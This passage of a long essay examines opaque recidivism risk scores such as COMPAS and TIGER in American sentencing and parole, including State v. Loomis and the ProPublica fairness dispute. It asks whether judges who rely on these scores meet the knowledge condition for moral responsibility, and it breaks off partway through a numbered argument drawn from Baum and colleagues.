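# Opaque risk scores in sentencing and parole, and the knowledge condition for responsibility

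## Responsibility, knowledge and opaque risk scores

A risk score is a number or label that gives a person's predicted chance of committing another crime. Judges in many American courts see one before passing sentence, and most parole boards see one before deciding whether to release a prisoner. Suppose a judge is sentencing a man for burglary, and his file contains the label "high risk". She does not know which facts about him produced the label or how much each fact counted, and she could not explain it to him. She gives him five years instead of the four she would have given without the label.

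Is the judge responsible for the fifth year of the sentence, and is she to blame for it if it was a mistake? She chose the sentence and signed the order, which suggests that she is. But most philosophers hold that people are responsible for an act only if they know, or could have known, certain things about it. The judge knows that she is sending a man to prison, for how long, and that the label was part of her reason, but she doesn't know how his history led to the label. The answer therefore depends on whether responsibility requires that knowledge.

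### The tools and their place in sentencing and parole

A risk assessment tool is a procedure that turns facts about a person into a risk score. *Assessing Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2019) describes these tools as using risk factors to predict an outcome, where a risk factor is any item that correlates with the outcome and comes before it in time. A risk factor need not cause the outcome. Depending on the tool, the outcome may be any new crime, only a violent crime, a missed court date, or a technical breach of probation, so "high risk" means little unless the outcome is specified.

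Some tools are short enough to fill in by hand. Virginia publishes its worksheet for larceny, which has five risk factors: the offender's age at the time of the offence, gender, earlier adult felony convictions, earlier adult incarcerations, and whether the offender was already under legal restraint such as probation. Other tools belong to companies that keep the workings secret, as the maker of COMPAS did in State v. Loomis, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case.

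Prisons and probation services used risk assessment tools to sort people for treatment and supervision long before courts used them, and *The Use of Risk Assessment at Sentencing* describes their arrival in sentencing as relatively recent. The scores can reach the judge through the presentence report, a background file on the defendant. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Using Offender Risk and Needs Assessment Information at Sentencing* (2011), Tennessee law requires these reports to cover the defendant's risks and needs on the basis of a validated instrument (one tested against what people went on to do). In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) put online a collection of sentencing reports that contain risk assessments. According to Garrett and Monahan, states have made the scores advisory, so the judge decides how much weight to give them.

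Reformers wanted the scores mostly to shorten sentences. Under the 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, a model statute from the American Law Institute, sentencing commissions are to look for unusually low-risk offenders, and courts may spare them prison. In Virginia, a score above the cutoff left the ordinary guideline sentence unchanged. A judge who adds a year for "high risk" is using the score for the opposite purpose and arguably needs a better reason for doing so.

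Wang's *Parole in Perspective* (2025) reviewed 35 states where parole boards still have discretion over release and found that most of the boards use a risk assessment tool at some point. In some states the guidelines amount to one worksheet that yields one score, though boards often depart from it. A score can also help a prisoner. Louisiana State University, whose researchers helped build the state's tool, TIGER, partly credits a low-risk rating for Theortric Givens's release from Angola prison after 44 years.

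### Control and knowledge

On the usual view, a person is responsible for an act if she meets two conditions. The control condition requires that she acted freely and had enough control over what she did. The knowledge condition, also called the epistemic condition, requires that she was aware, or able to be aware, of the relevant facts about the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers used to think that control was the interesting condition and knowledge the straightforward one, but this has changed in the last twenty years or so.

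The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out two accounts of how much control responsibility requires. On one standard account, the person must have been able to act otherwise. On the other, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed, she need only have guided the act herself, through a way of deciding that responds to reasons, even if something would have forced the same result anyway. A judge with an advisory score likely has enough control on either account, because she could have ignored the score, and a good argument from the defence might have led her to do so.

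Louisiana's parole board is in a different position because a 2024 law allows only prisoners with a low-risk TIGER rating to plead their case before it. ProPublica and Verite News reported in 2025 that no other state uses scores to rule people out automatically. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 with a 20-year sentence for drug offences, already had a hearing date when prison officials wrote to tell him that a moderate rating had made him ineligible. In 2021 the board had released Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record. At Allen's hearing a board member, Alvin Roche', asked him, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Knowing how far to trust TIGER was useful to Roche' because the board could still release Allen. Even knowing every weight in the formula would not have let the board help Alexander, since it never got to hear him. If anyone is responsible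 for cancelling his hearing, it is the people who wrote the rule.

The two conditions overlap, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes views that make knowledge part of control. On these views, a person cannot guide her actions by reasons she is unaware of. If the label reflects something the judge ought to disregard, she cannot correct for it, because she does not know it is there.

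### Four things a judge may need to be aware of

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. It seems that we can blame John only if he was aware of certain things, and philosophers have proposed four.

To be responsible for an act, a person must know what he is doing under a fitting description. If he presses a button that he takes for a light switch, he knows that he is pressing a button but not that he is starting a treadmill with Mary on it. Something similar can happen with a risk score. Wang points out that the tools already include many of the factors that parole boards are supposed to weigh separately. A judge who adds time for a man's old convictions, and more for a risk label based on the same convictions, may not know that she is counting his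 record twice.

He must also be aware of the act's *moral significance*, though philosophers disagree about what this requires. Some think John must believe that his act is wrong. Others think he need only be aware of the feature that makes it wrong, in this case the harm to Mary, whatever he believes about right and wrong. Suppose a judge knows that a tool gives men extra points for being men, and she adds the year without ever considering that this might be unfair. She meets the second requirement but not the first. The disagreement matters for risk scores because a judge may well assume that any tool the state gives her is fair. That assumption protects her from blame if blame requires a belief in wrongdoing. If awareness of the feature is enough, she is protected only until she learns what goes into the score.

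John also needs some idea of the *consequences*. Some philosophers require that he foresaw a broken arm, others only that he foresaw somebody might be harmed, and many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A judge can foresee, without access to the formula, that a man with a high score may sit in prison for a crime he was never going to commit. Garrett and Monahan report that in Virginia 44 percent of the drug offenders in the tool's higher-risk group had a new felony conviction within three years of release, compared with 12 percent of the low-risk group, so most of the higher-risk group had none. In its guidance for parole boards, the National Institute of Corrections also warns that the tools' conclusions apply to groups, while boards have to judge individuals.

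The remaining candidate is awareness of alternatives. Neil Levy holds that people are blameworthy only if they believed they had other options. A judge who wrongly thinks the label obliges her to give five years does not believe she could give four. Carolina Sartorio disagrees with this requirement, arguing that a person can be blameworthy even if she knows she could not have done otherwise, as long as that belief does not interfere with her deliberation.

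Opacity mainly makes it harder for judges to know what they are doing when they use a score, and which features of that act might make it wrong. They can learn that a score is advisory, and that people with high scores often do not reoffend, without anyone examining how the tool works.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the awareness has to be in the judge's mind when she acts. Suppose a judge heard at a training day that nobody had tested the tool on local defendants, but on a busy afternoon two years later she does not think of it. Michael Zimmerman and others require conscious belief at the moment of action, so on their view she is unaware. Their opponents point to a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food, yet still seems blameworthy. The opponents are probably right, because on the strict view a judge could avoid blame by taking care not to think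 about her scores.

### Why true belief may be enough

The name "knowledge condition" is slightly misleading, because many of the philosophers who work on it deny that it requires knowledge. Gideon Rosen's case of the poisoner Dorfman shows why. Dorfman puts arsenic in his wife's tea, and she dies, as he planned. But he bought the arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, so he wasn't justified in believing it was arsenic. His true belief was too poorly supported to count as knowledge, but he is no less to blame for her death.

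A comparable case is a judge who believes, only from courthouse gossip, that a tool overstates young men's risk, and who relies on it anyway to give a young man an extra year. If the gossip is right, she cannot excuse herself by saying that she did not strictly know. Some philosophers require the belief to be reasonable as well as true. That requirement might excuse her, but it might also excuse Dorfman, which is an awkward result. Zimmerman and Ishtiyaque Haji, by contrast, do not even require the belief to be true. On their view, she is to blame for doing what she believed was wrong, whether or not the gossip was right.

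Rosen's case is only a limited guide to opaque scores, though. Dorfman believes the worst about what he is doing, whereas a judge given an unexplained label may have no belief about how it was produced. The case does not settle what to think of her. Meeting the knowledge condition also does not make a decision a good one. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment* (2017) gathered answers from 43 states and found no local validation for 58 percent of the tools that states had bought, although the numbers behind that figure are small. A judge who trusts a tool without local validation and happens to be right about a defendant has a true belief, which may be all the awareness that responsibility requires, but it is weak support for imprisoning someone for a year.

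### Direct and derivative responsibility, blame and the law

If a judge meets every condition for responsibility as she passes sentence, her responsibility is direct. If she fails one of them but met it at some suitable earlier time, her responsibility may be derivative, and philosophers speak of "tracing" it back to that time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pilot who starts her take-off without knowing that she has left on the gust lock, which holds the plane's control surfaces still on the ground. She is blameworthy if she is to blame for not knowing. A judge who skipped the briefing on a risk tool, and months later adds a year to a sentence without understanding the tool's label, is in much the same position. Most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance, or ignorance that a person is to blame for, does not fully excuse her, though they disagree about what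 makes ignorance culpable.

Blameworthiness is also different from answerability. A person is blameworthy if she is a fitting target of blame, which many philosophers, after P. F. Strawson, connect with resentment. She is answerable for an act if others may rightly ask for her reasons, whether or not blame is due. David Shoemaker, among others, uses the term differently, tying it to a person's evaluative judgements. The burglar may ask why he got five years and not four even if the judge did nothing wrong. An opaque score hurts the judge most directly here, because the only reason she can give him for the fifth year is the label itself. Garrett and Monahan quote a judge of the Iowa Court of Appeals who objected to "mere conclusions" being "mounted on spikes and paraded around our courtrooms" with no statistics to put them in context.

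Legal liability is different again, because it concerns what a court can make someone pay or suffer. The law sometimes holds people liable who did nothing blameworthy, as with strict liability for defective products, and sometimes spares people who are to blame. American judges, for example, are immune from suits for damages over almost anything they do on the bench, so the burglar's inability to sue does not settle whether the judge is to blame. An appeal court might also strike out the fifth year without thinking any less of her.

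### Three sources of opacity

A tool is opaque to someone who relies on it if they cannot tell how it reached its output. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, each of which hides something different from a different person.

A risk score can be opaque for three reasons. The first is secrecy. When a company treats its formula as a trade secret, its own staff can see the formula but the judge, the defendant and the defence lawyer cannot. The second is a lack of technical training. The formula may be public, and a statistician could read it, but the judge does not understand it. The third is the complexity of learned models, which are prediction rules whose weights or structure a computer fitted to past data. When such a model combines a great many inputs in ways that no person wrote down, even the people who built it may be unable to explain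 why one man was scored as high risk, although they can see every number in the model.

It is easy to mistake why a risk score is opaque. "We have no idea of how they come up with these scores," Alexander told ProPublica and Verite News. This does not necessarily mean that TIGER is too complicated for anyone to follow. The reporters could list many of its factors, including work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations. For a newer set of algorithms, LSU researchers describe using logistic regression, a standard method that fits a weight to each factor, and a statistician can read those weights directly. But a published formula would have been little use to Alexander without someone to explain it, because he left school in the fourth grade and cannot read or write.

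The source of the opacity also affects who has an excuse. If a company's secrecy kept the judge from learning that a score counted something it should not have, the company does not share whatever excuse she has, because it knew. If the state published the formula and she could not understand it, her excuse depends on whether she should have done something about that, or whether the court system that gave her scores without training should have. With a sufficiently complex learned model, there may be nobody who had the missing knowledge, and the developer may need an excuse as much as the judge does.

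## How a risk score is made and what the judge learns of it

The developers of a risk assessment tool start with records of past offenders. They choose an outcome to predict, such as a new arrest within two years, and fit a formula that links it to other facts in the records. The formula gives each new person a raw score. Software then ranks that score against the scores of a comparison group and converts the rank into a number from one to ten or a label such as "high". Some information is lost at each step, and the judge usually sees only the final number or label.

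COMPAS, the tool in State v. Loomis, is a good example of these steps, even though part of its formula is secret. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), published a guide for users, and journalists later obtained thousands of COMPAS scores. The first version dates from 1998, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018).

### Past records and fitted weights

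Records mostly hold counts and categories. One COMPAS item, which appears in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), is the number of earlier arrests, adult and juvenile combined. Two men with twelve arrests each get the same entry for this item, even if the courts convicted one of them every time and dropped most of the charges against the other.

The builders also need an outcome they can count. They would presumably like to predict crime, but nobody has a record of every crime, so they often use arrests instead. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that in a 2009 study, Northpointe counted people as recidivists if they had a new arrest serious enough for fingerprinting that led to a charge and a court filing. This measure misses a man who burgles houses for two years without getting caught, and it includes a man whom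 the police arrest and charge by mistake. Two people who behave in the same way may also be counted differently because one lives where the police patrol more.

A single outcome can also cover very different crimes. Northpointe meant its general recidivism score to predict any new misdemeanor or felony within two years, so shoplifting and armed robbery count equally. A judge considering an extra year in prison to protect the public probably cares a good deal about which of the two to expect. COMPAS has a separate score for violence, but violent crimes are harder to predict because they are much rarer.

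Next comes the formula. Suppose a state fits a model with only two inputs and gets:

log-odds of a new arrest = −1.0 + 0.30 × (prior arrests) − 0.04 × (age − 18)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A computer chose the three numbers because they fit the old records best. (The model is invented, and real tools have more inputs.)

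A 22-year-old with three prior arrests has log-odds of −1.0 + 0.90 − 0.16 = −0.26. The formula 1/(1 + e^−*x*) converts log-odds *x* into a probability, here 43.5 percent. A 45-year-old with the same three arrests gets −1.0 + 0.90 − 1.08 = −1.18, or 23.5 percent. He would need six prior arrests to reach 43 percent. In this model, being 23 years younger raises the score about as much as three more arrests.

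Nothing about a person affects the score unless it is an input. If the 22-year-old stopped drinking last year and moved away from the friends he used to steal with, his score stays at 43.5 percent. The formula also doesn't show why an input raises or lowers the score. Age might lower it because people become less impulsive, or because the police pay less attention to older men. The weight would be 0.04 in either case, so someone who knew the whole formula still wouldn't know which explanation was right.

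### From raw score to label

A raw score of −0.26 would mean little to most judges, so the vendor converts it to a number from 1 to 10. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the software ranks the raw scores of a comparison group, which Northpointe calls a norm group, and divides them into ten parts of roughly equal size. A person whose score falls in the lowest part gets a 1, and one whose score falls in the highest gets a 10. On the main risk scales, 1 to 4 is "low", 5 to 7 is "medium" and 8 to 10 is "high".

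The judge therefore gets a rank, not a probability. About three in ten people in the comparison group will be rated "high" however many of them reoffend. The guide warns that "decile scores can only be interpreted in a relative sense". If the comparison group consists of very violent people, a low score for violence may not mean a low risk of violence.

Ranking also hides the distances between people. On the general recidivism scale, raw scores in the comparison group ran from about −2.8 to 1.9. Everyone above 0.6 gets a 10, and that band is wider than the bands for 5 through 9 combined, so two men with a 10 can be further apart in raw score than a man with a 5 and a man with a 9. People who score 8, 9 or 10 then all get the same label.

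The same score can have different labels within one report. On the substance abuse scale, which measures a need for treatment, a 5 is already labeled "highly probable", while a 5 for recidivism is "medium". A sample report from Northpointe shows both kinds of scale as bars on the same page.

A different comparison group can change a person's label even if nothing about him has changed. Suppose that in the invented model, the top 30 percent of the comparison group have log-odds of −0.30 or higher. The 22-year-old with three arrests (−0.26) and a 45-year-old with six (−0.28) are both labeled "high". If the state switches to a comparison group of prisoners, whose top 30 percent starts at 0.10, both men drop to "medium", though the model's estimate of each man's chance of a new arrest stays the same.

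Wisconsin had been ranking its offenders against people from other states. A draft report titled *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups* describes this comparison group as 7,381 people from New York, Michigan, Ohio, Georgia, Wyoming and California, assessed in 2004 and 2005. The mix was odd, since all the New Yorkers were on probation and all the Georgians were in prison. Wisconsin's prisoners scored higher than this group, and its offenders in the community scored lower. The draft recommended ranking Wisconsin offenders against other Wisconsin offenders. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a notice to staff that took effect that January, described using a comparable local population as an important step.

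This exercise, called norming, changes only the group with which the software compares an offender. It is easy to confuse with validation, but a state that has done only norming knows how its offenders compare on the scale and has no local evidence that the scale predicts anything.

### How much of the score is youth

Age is the clearest example of why the lost information matters. Young people reoffend more, so a tool designed to predict accurately will tend to give them higher scores. But courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency. In Miller v. Alabama (2012), the US Supreme Court barred mandatory life sentences without parole for juveniles because it considered them less culpable than adults, and several states have more lenient rules for offenders in their early twenties.

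Not all judges behave this way. Stevenson and Slobogin cite Jaejong Wu and Cassia Spohn's review of about 60 studies, of which 40 percent found longer sentences for older offenders and 57 percent found shorter ones. But a judge who does want to go easier on a 22-year-old needs to know whether the risk label already counts his age against him.

Age predicts a defendant's COMPAS score for violent recidivism much better than criminal history does. Stevenson and Slobogin could not see the formula, so they tried to reconstruct it from 4,020 scores from Broward County, Florida, by testing how well various facts about the defendants predicted their scores. Age alone explained 57 percent of the variation in the violent recidivism score, while criminal history, including current charges, juvenile arrests, prior arrests and earlier prison terms, explained only about 20 percent. After they accounted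 for all the other facts they had, age still explained an additional 48 percentage points. Age mattered less for the general recidivism score, where it alone explained 27 percent.

These percentages describe differences between people's scores, so they do not show that 57 percent of one man's score comes from his age. Stevenson and Slobogin also lacked some of the inputs, such as employment, so part of the apparent effect of age may come from young people having worse jobs. They reply, correctly, that the young get higher scores either way, but a judge who wanted to correct for the effect would have to know whether it came from age itself or from an input such as employment.

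Stevenson and Slobogin imagine two defendants. James is 18 and faces a charge of marijuana possession, with another such charge pending and one missed court date. Carl is 40, faces a charge of aggravated assault, and has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. Stevenson and Slobogin think it very possible that both would get the same COMPAS score for violence. The score may be an accurate forecast for both men. But "high risk of violence" sounds like a description of someone's character, and while Carl arguably earned that label, James got it mostly because he is 18. A judge who gives James a year less for his youth and a year more for his label may not realise that she has counted his age both for and against him.

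In terms of the knowledge condition, the judge knows that she is adding a year because of a risk label, but not that she is adding it because the defendant is young. She would most likely object to that second description of her act.

Secrecy only partly explains why judges don't know what goes into a score. On Virginia's public worksheet for larceny, an 18-year-old gets 21 points more than a 50-year-old who is otherwise the same, while three or more adult felony convictions add 15. Any judge in Virginia could look this up, but the total doesn't show how many points came from age and how many from convictions.

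### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three charges on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing. The presentence report came with a COMPAS bar chart showing that Loomis scored high on all three measures: pretrial risk, general recidivism and violent recidivism.

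The same presentence report included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecution nevertheless asked the judge, Scott Horne, to use them in choosing the sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

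Horne gave him consecutive sentences of four years for fleeing and seven for taking the car. Six of the eleven years were in confinement and five under supervision outside. Secondary sources often misreport the sentence. Stevenson and Slobogin, for example, report fifteen to twenty years, although the maximum for the two charges was seventeen and a half.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that a court using COMPAS did not know how the tool compared a defendant's history with other people's, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The comparison group was a matter of record, so someone in the corrections system could have told the court where those people came from. Judge Horne said he had used the score only to corroborate his other findings and would have given the same sentence without it.

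That may be so. The COMPAS report listed twelve earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, enough to make a judge doubtful about probation. But Horne said it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people are not very reliable about what they would have done. The word "corroborate" is also a problem because of the double counting that Wang described. According to Northpointe, the risk scores depend largely on criminal history.

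Northpointe treated COMPAS as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors or calculated the scores. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, noting that he could check 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the number of arrests, and could argue that his scores were wrong. He could do both, but if the report had listed twelve arrests instead of eleven, he could not have found out whether the error changed his scores.

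The secrecy also caused trouble for the court when Loomis objected to the use of gender, because the two sides could not agree on what COMPAS did with it. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, without settling which account was right. Northpointe's guide describes separate comparison groups for men and women, which supports the state's account but doesn't rule out that gender is also used elsewhere. High scores still corresponded to different reoffending rates in Broward County, where ProPublica found that 61 percent of the men with a high score reoffended within two years, but only 48 percent of the women.

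The court allowed judges to go on considering COMPAS, on the condition that presentence reports carry a written warning. The warning has to tell the judge that:

- the vendor has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and determines scores;
- the scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk;
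- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and states must keep monitoring and re-norming such tools as populations change;
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer of COMPAS had said he did not design it for use at sentencing.

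The court also limited how judges may use a score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may consider it when deciding whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the deciding factor. They may also use it as one factor in diverting low-risk people from prison and in setting the terms of probation. A judge who uses a score must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

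These limits are hard to reconcile with what Horne said when he ruled out probation. The court reconciled them by accepting his later account and concluding that he had given the score "little or no weight". Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, in the sense of depending on it. The distinction makes sense in principle but is hard to apply, because a judge who considers a label has to give it some weight, and it is unclear how she should choose that weight if she doesn't know what went into the label.

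Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but bluntly criticized how the court had reached it. She wrote that the justices repeatedly asked both sides at oral argument how COMPAS worked, and that "[f]ew answers were available." Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but her colleagues refused it without giving a reason. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would also have required trial judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record before using it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

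The warnings are better than nothing, because a judge who reads them can no longer say that nobody told her the formula was secret or that the tool had no local validation. But she mostly learns from them what she does not know. They contain no weights or error rates, so she knows that she ought to discount the score but not by how much. One of the warnings may already have been out of date when the court issued it in July 2016, because the corrections department's notice about ranking offenders against a Wisconsin population had taken effect six months earlier.

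### What people can measure without the formula

Anyone who has a tool's scores and later finds out who reoffended can count how often the tool was wrong without knowing its formula.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 300 will reoffend. A tool flags 180 of them (60 percent) as high risk, along with 175 (25 percent) of the 700 who will not reoffend. Of the 355 people it flags, 180 reoffend, or about 51 percent. This share is the tool's *positive predictive value*. Of the 645 people it does not flag, 120 reoffend, or about 19 percent.

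The tool is useful because the people it flags are more than two and a half times as likely to reoffend as the others. Yet a judge who assumes that a flagged man will reoffend is wrong about half the time. The tool's positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is. If only 100 of the 1,000 people were going to reoffend, the same tool would flag 60 of them and 225 of the others, and the value would fall to 21 percent. Violent crime is rarer than crime in general, so flags for violence are usually much less reliable than they seem.

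ProPublica's reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and looked up who had a new arrest within two years. They had two years of information on 7,214 people and treated both "medium" and "high" scores as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored as higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
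| Scored as low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Had a new arrest, among those scored as higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score, and white defendants who were rearrested were more likely than black ones to have received a low score. Northpointe disputed the analysis and pointed to the last row. A higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten people in each group who received one were rearrested.

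Both sets of figures can be right at once, and the reason is arithmetical. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends and PPV the positive predictive value. Then:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × share of reoffenders flagged

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. If two groups have the same PPV and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each, the group with the higher *p* must have the higher false positive rate. In Broward County, *p*/(1 − *p*) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so an imperfect tool could not have equal values for both groups on every row of the table.

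So the dispute was really about which kind of equality matters, rather than what COMPAS did. A judge who knew every weight in the formula would still have to decide that for herself. Another worry, which the arithmetic does not address, is that the 51 and 39 percent are arrest rates and may partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

The Broward figures have some weaknesses. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found an error rate of 3.75 percent in a random sample of 400 cases. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in how ProPublica had assembled the two-year data. Sampling mistakes affect the positive predictive value more than the false positive rate, because that value rises and falls with the share of reoffenders in the sample, so the 63 and 59 percent are probably best read as approximate.

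Even so, these figures give a judge information that the label doesn't. In Broward County, 31 percent of people with a "low" score were arrested again within two years, a higher rate than most people would call low. ProPublica reports that the predictions of violent crime were correct only 20 percent of the time, close to the 21 percent in the invented example with a rare outcome.

### Comparisons with people and simpler models

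An error rate is easier to judge when compared with an alternative. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited people online, gave them seven facts about each defendant in a group from Broward County, and asked them to predict who would reoffend. The recruits had little or no experience of criminal justice. Individually, they were slightly less accurate than COMPAS, but their pooled answers were slightly more accurate. Dressel and Farid also found that a model using only age and number of prior convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

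The second result fits with other evidence. In her opinion in Loomis, Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, in which gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. Stevenson and Slobogin found that age and prior arrests between them explained 68 percent of the variation in the violence score, against 72 percent for everything they had. If COMPAS is mostly age and arrests, it is not surprising that a model with little else in it performs similarly. (Whether courts should therefore switch to simpler models is a separate matter.)

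In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the vendor, equivant, objected that Dressel and Farid had not tested their model on an independent sample and had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. Most of the 137 items measure needs, such as treatment or housing, and play no part in the risk score. Northpointe's own guide supports this, since it lists 25 items for the general recidivism score and 28 for the violence score.

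The company was likely right about the inputs, but the mistake was easy to make. Angwin and colleagues had written that the scores came from 137 questions, and the vendor would give them only the basics of its formula, including that it includes education and whether a defendant has a job. If the number of inputs was unclear to researchers studying the tool, a judge with a bar chart had little chance of knowing it.

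Nearly half the defendants in Dressel and Farid's data reoffended, which makes guessing relatively easy for people. When other researchers repeated the experiment with less common outcomes, the algorithms did better than the people, and they generally did better as the conditions came closer to those of a real court. Dressel and Farid's finding still holds for the conditions they tested, but it is weak evidence that a judge would do as well without a tool.

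### What validation studies report

Official validations usually report a different figure, the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1.0.

For COMPAS the figure is mostly around 0.7. Northpointe's guide lists studies with results from 0.65 to 0.74, and Northpointe describes anything from 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong. One of these, a 2010 California study, found 0.70 for general recidivism but only 0.65 for violence. Using a closely related measure, ProPublica got 0.64 for the three labels and 0.66 for the ten-point scores, so a little accuracy is lost when the vendor converts scores into labels. New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) studied 16,303 people on probation outside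 New York City and got 0.71, with rearrest rates rising at each step from 1 to 10.

Newer tests are of limited help to a sentencing judge. The most recent, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), concerns misconduct inside a New Mexico jail, which is a different outcome from recidivism and has its own scale. For Wisconsin, Loudermilk Bhatia's student thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (2024), used the corrections department's data and found that COMPAS was valid for recidivism at a general level. The thesis also called for rigorous external validation. Eight years earlier, the state's highest court had told judges that no validation study existed for Wisconsin.

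An AUC of 0.71 describes how well the tool ranks pairs of people, but a judge never has to choose between a pair. It does not mean that 71 percent of the predictions are correct, or that 71 percent of the people with a high score will reoffend. Even Abrahamson, who had studied COMPAS more closely than most judges ever will, misdescribed the New York result in a footnote as "71% accuracy". To estimate the chance that one "high risk" man will reoffend, a judge would also need to know where the vendor drew the line for "high" and how common reoffending is among people like those in her court.

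## Whether a judge must know how the score was reached or only how reliable it is

Suppose the judge in the burglary case learns that a researcher followed 1,000 people from her county and found that 51 percent of those labeled "high risk" reoffended, compared with 19 percent of the others. She still doesn't know which facts about the man produced his label. If the tool reached it in an objectionable way, is she responsible for that too when she adds the fifth year?

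In *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency*, Ryberg complains that people keep objecting to opaque algorithms at sentencing without working out exactly what is wrong with them. One possible answer is that a judge who acts on a score she can't explain doesn't know what she is doing, even if the score is usually accurate. The opposing view is that she only needs to know that the score is reliable, much as a doctor can use a brain scan without understanding the scanner. Most philosophers who defend these views write about hiring, medicine or science, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to judges.

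### Ignorance of the instrument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle lists what a person may be ignorant of when he acts: who he is, what he is doing, what or whom he is acting on, what instrument he is using, to what end, and how. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, points out that philosophers often ignore the instrument. It is not among the four kinds of awareness they usually discuss today (of the act, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives).

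Coeckelbergh thinks the instrument matters because people increasingly act with technology they don't understand. One of his examples is a judge who bases a decision on a computer's estimate of the risk of reoffending without knowing how the computer produced it. He argues that such a judge does not know her instrument well enough, and so in a sense does not know what she is doing. He calls this at least a morally problematic overreliance on the software, and perhaps a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility.

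But a person can know what he is doing with an instrument without knowing how it works. Most drivers couldn't explain how their brakes work, but a driver who brakes too late still knows what he has done. Aristotle gives the example of a man who thinks that the spear he is holding has a button on its point. The man is wrong about the one fact that makes his thrust a killing rather than practice, and it is irrelevant whether he knows how the smith forged the spear.

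So a judge's ignorance about her tool should matter only if the fact she doesn't know changes what she is doing to the defendant. Coeckelbergh says little about which facts would do that, but an argument about a hiring manager covers them in more detail.

### Herbert and April

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a manager, Herbert, who has to fill a senior post. His software recommends excluding April, a Black woman, and he excludes her. The software is biased against Black women, but it is officially accredited, and Herbert reasonably believes it has no such bias.

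Herbert's act can be described as rejecting April's application, as following a recommendation, and as discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues hold that a person is responsible for an act only under the descriptions he is in a position to know. So Herbert may be responsible for rejecting April's application but not for discriminating against her.

Their argument also covers cases in which the user and the software disagree. It goes roughly as follows:

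1. A person is directly responsible for an act only under descriptions that he is in a position to know.
2. Someone who follows an unexplained recommendation is not in a position to know why the software made it.
3. So if the software made it because of race, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating, and he is not directly responsible for discriminating.
4. If he disagrees with the software, and his own reasons are good but not conclusive, he cannot tell which side is mistaken.
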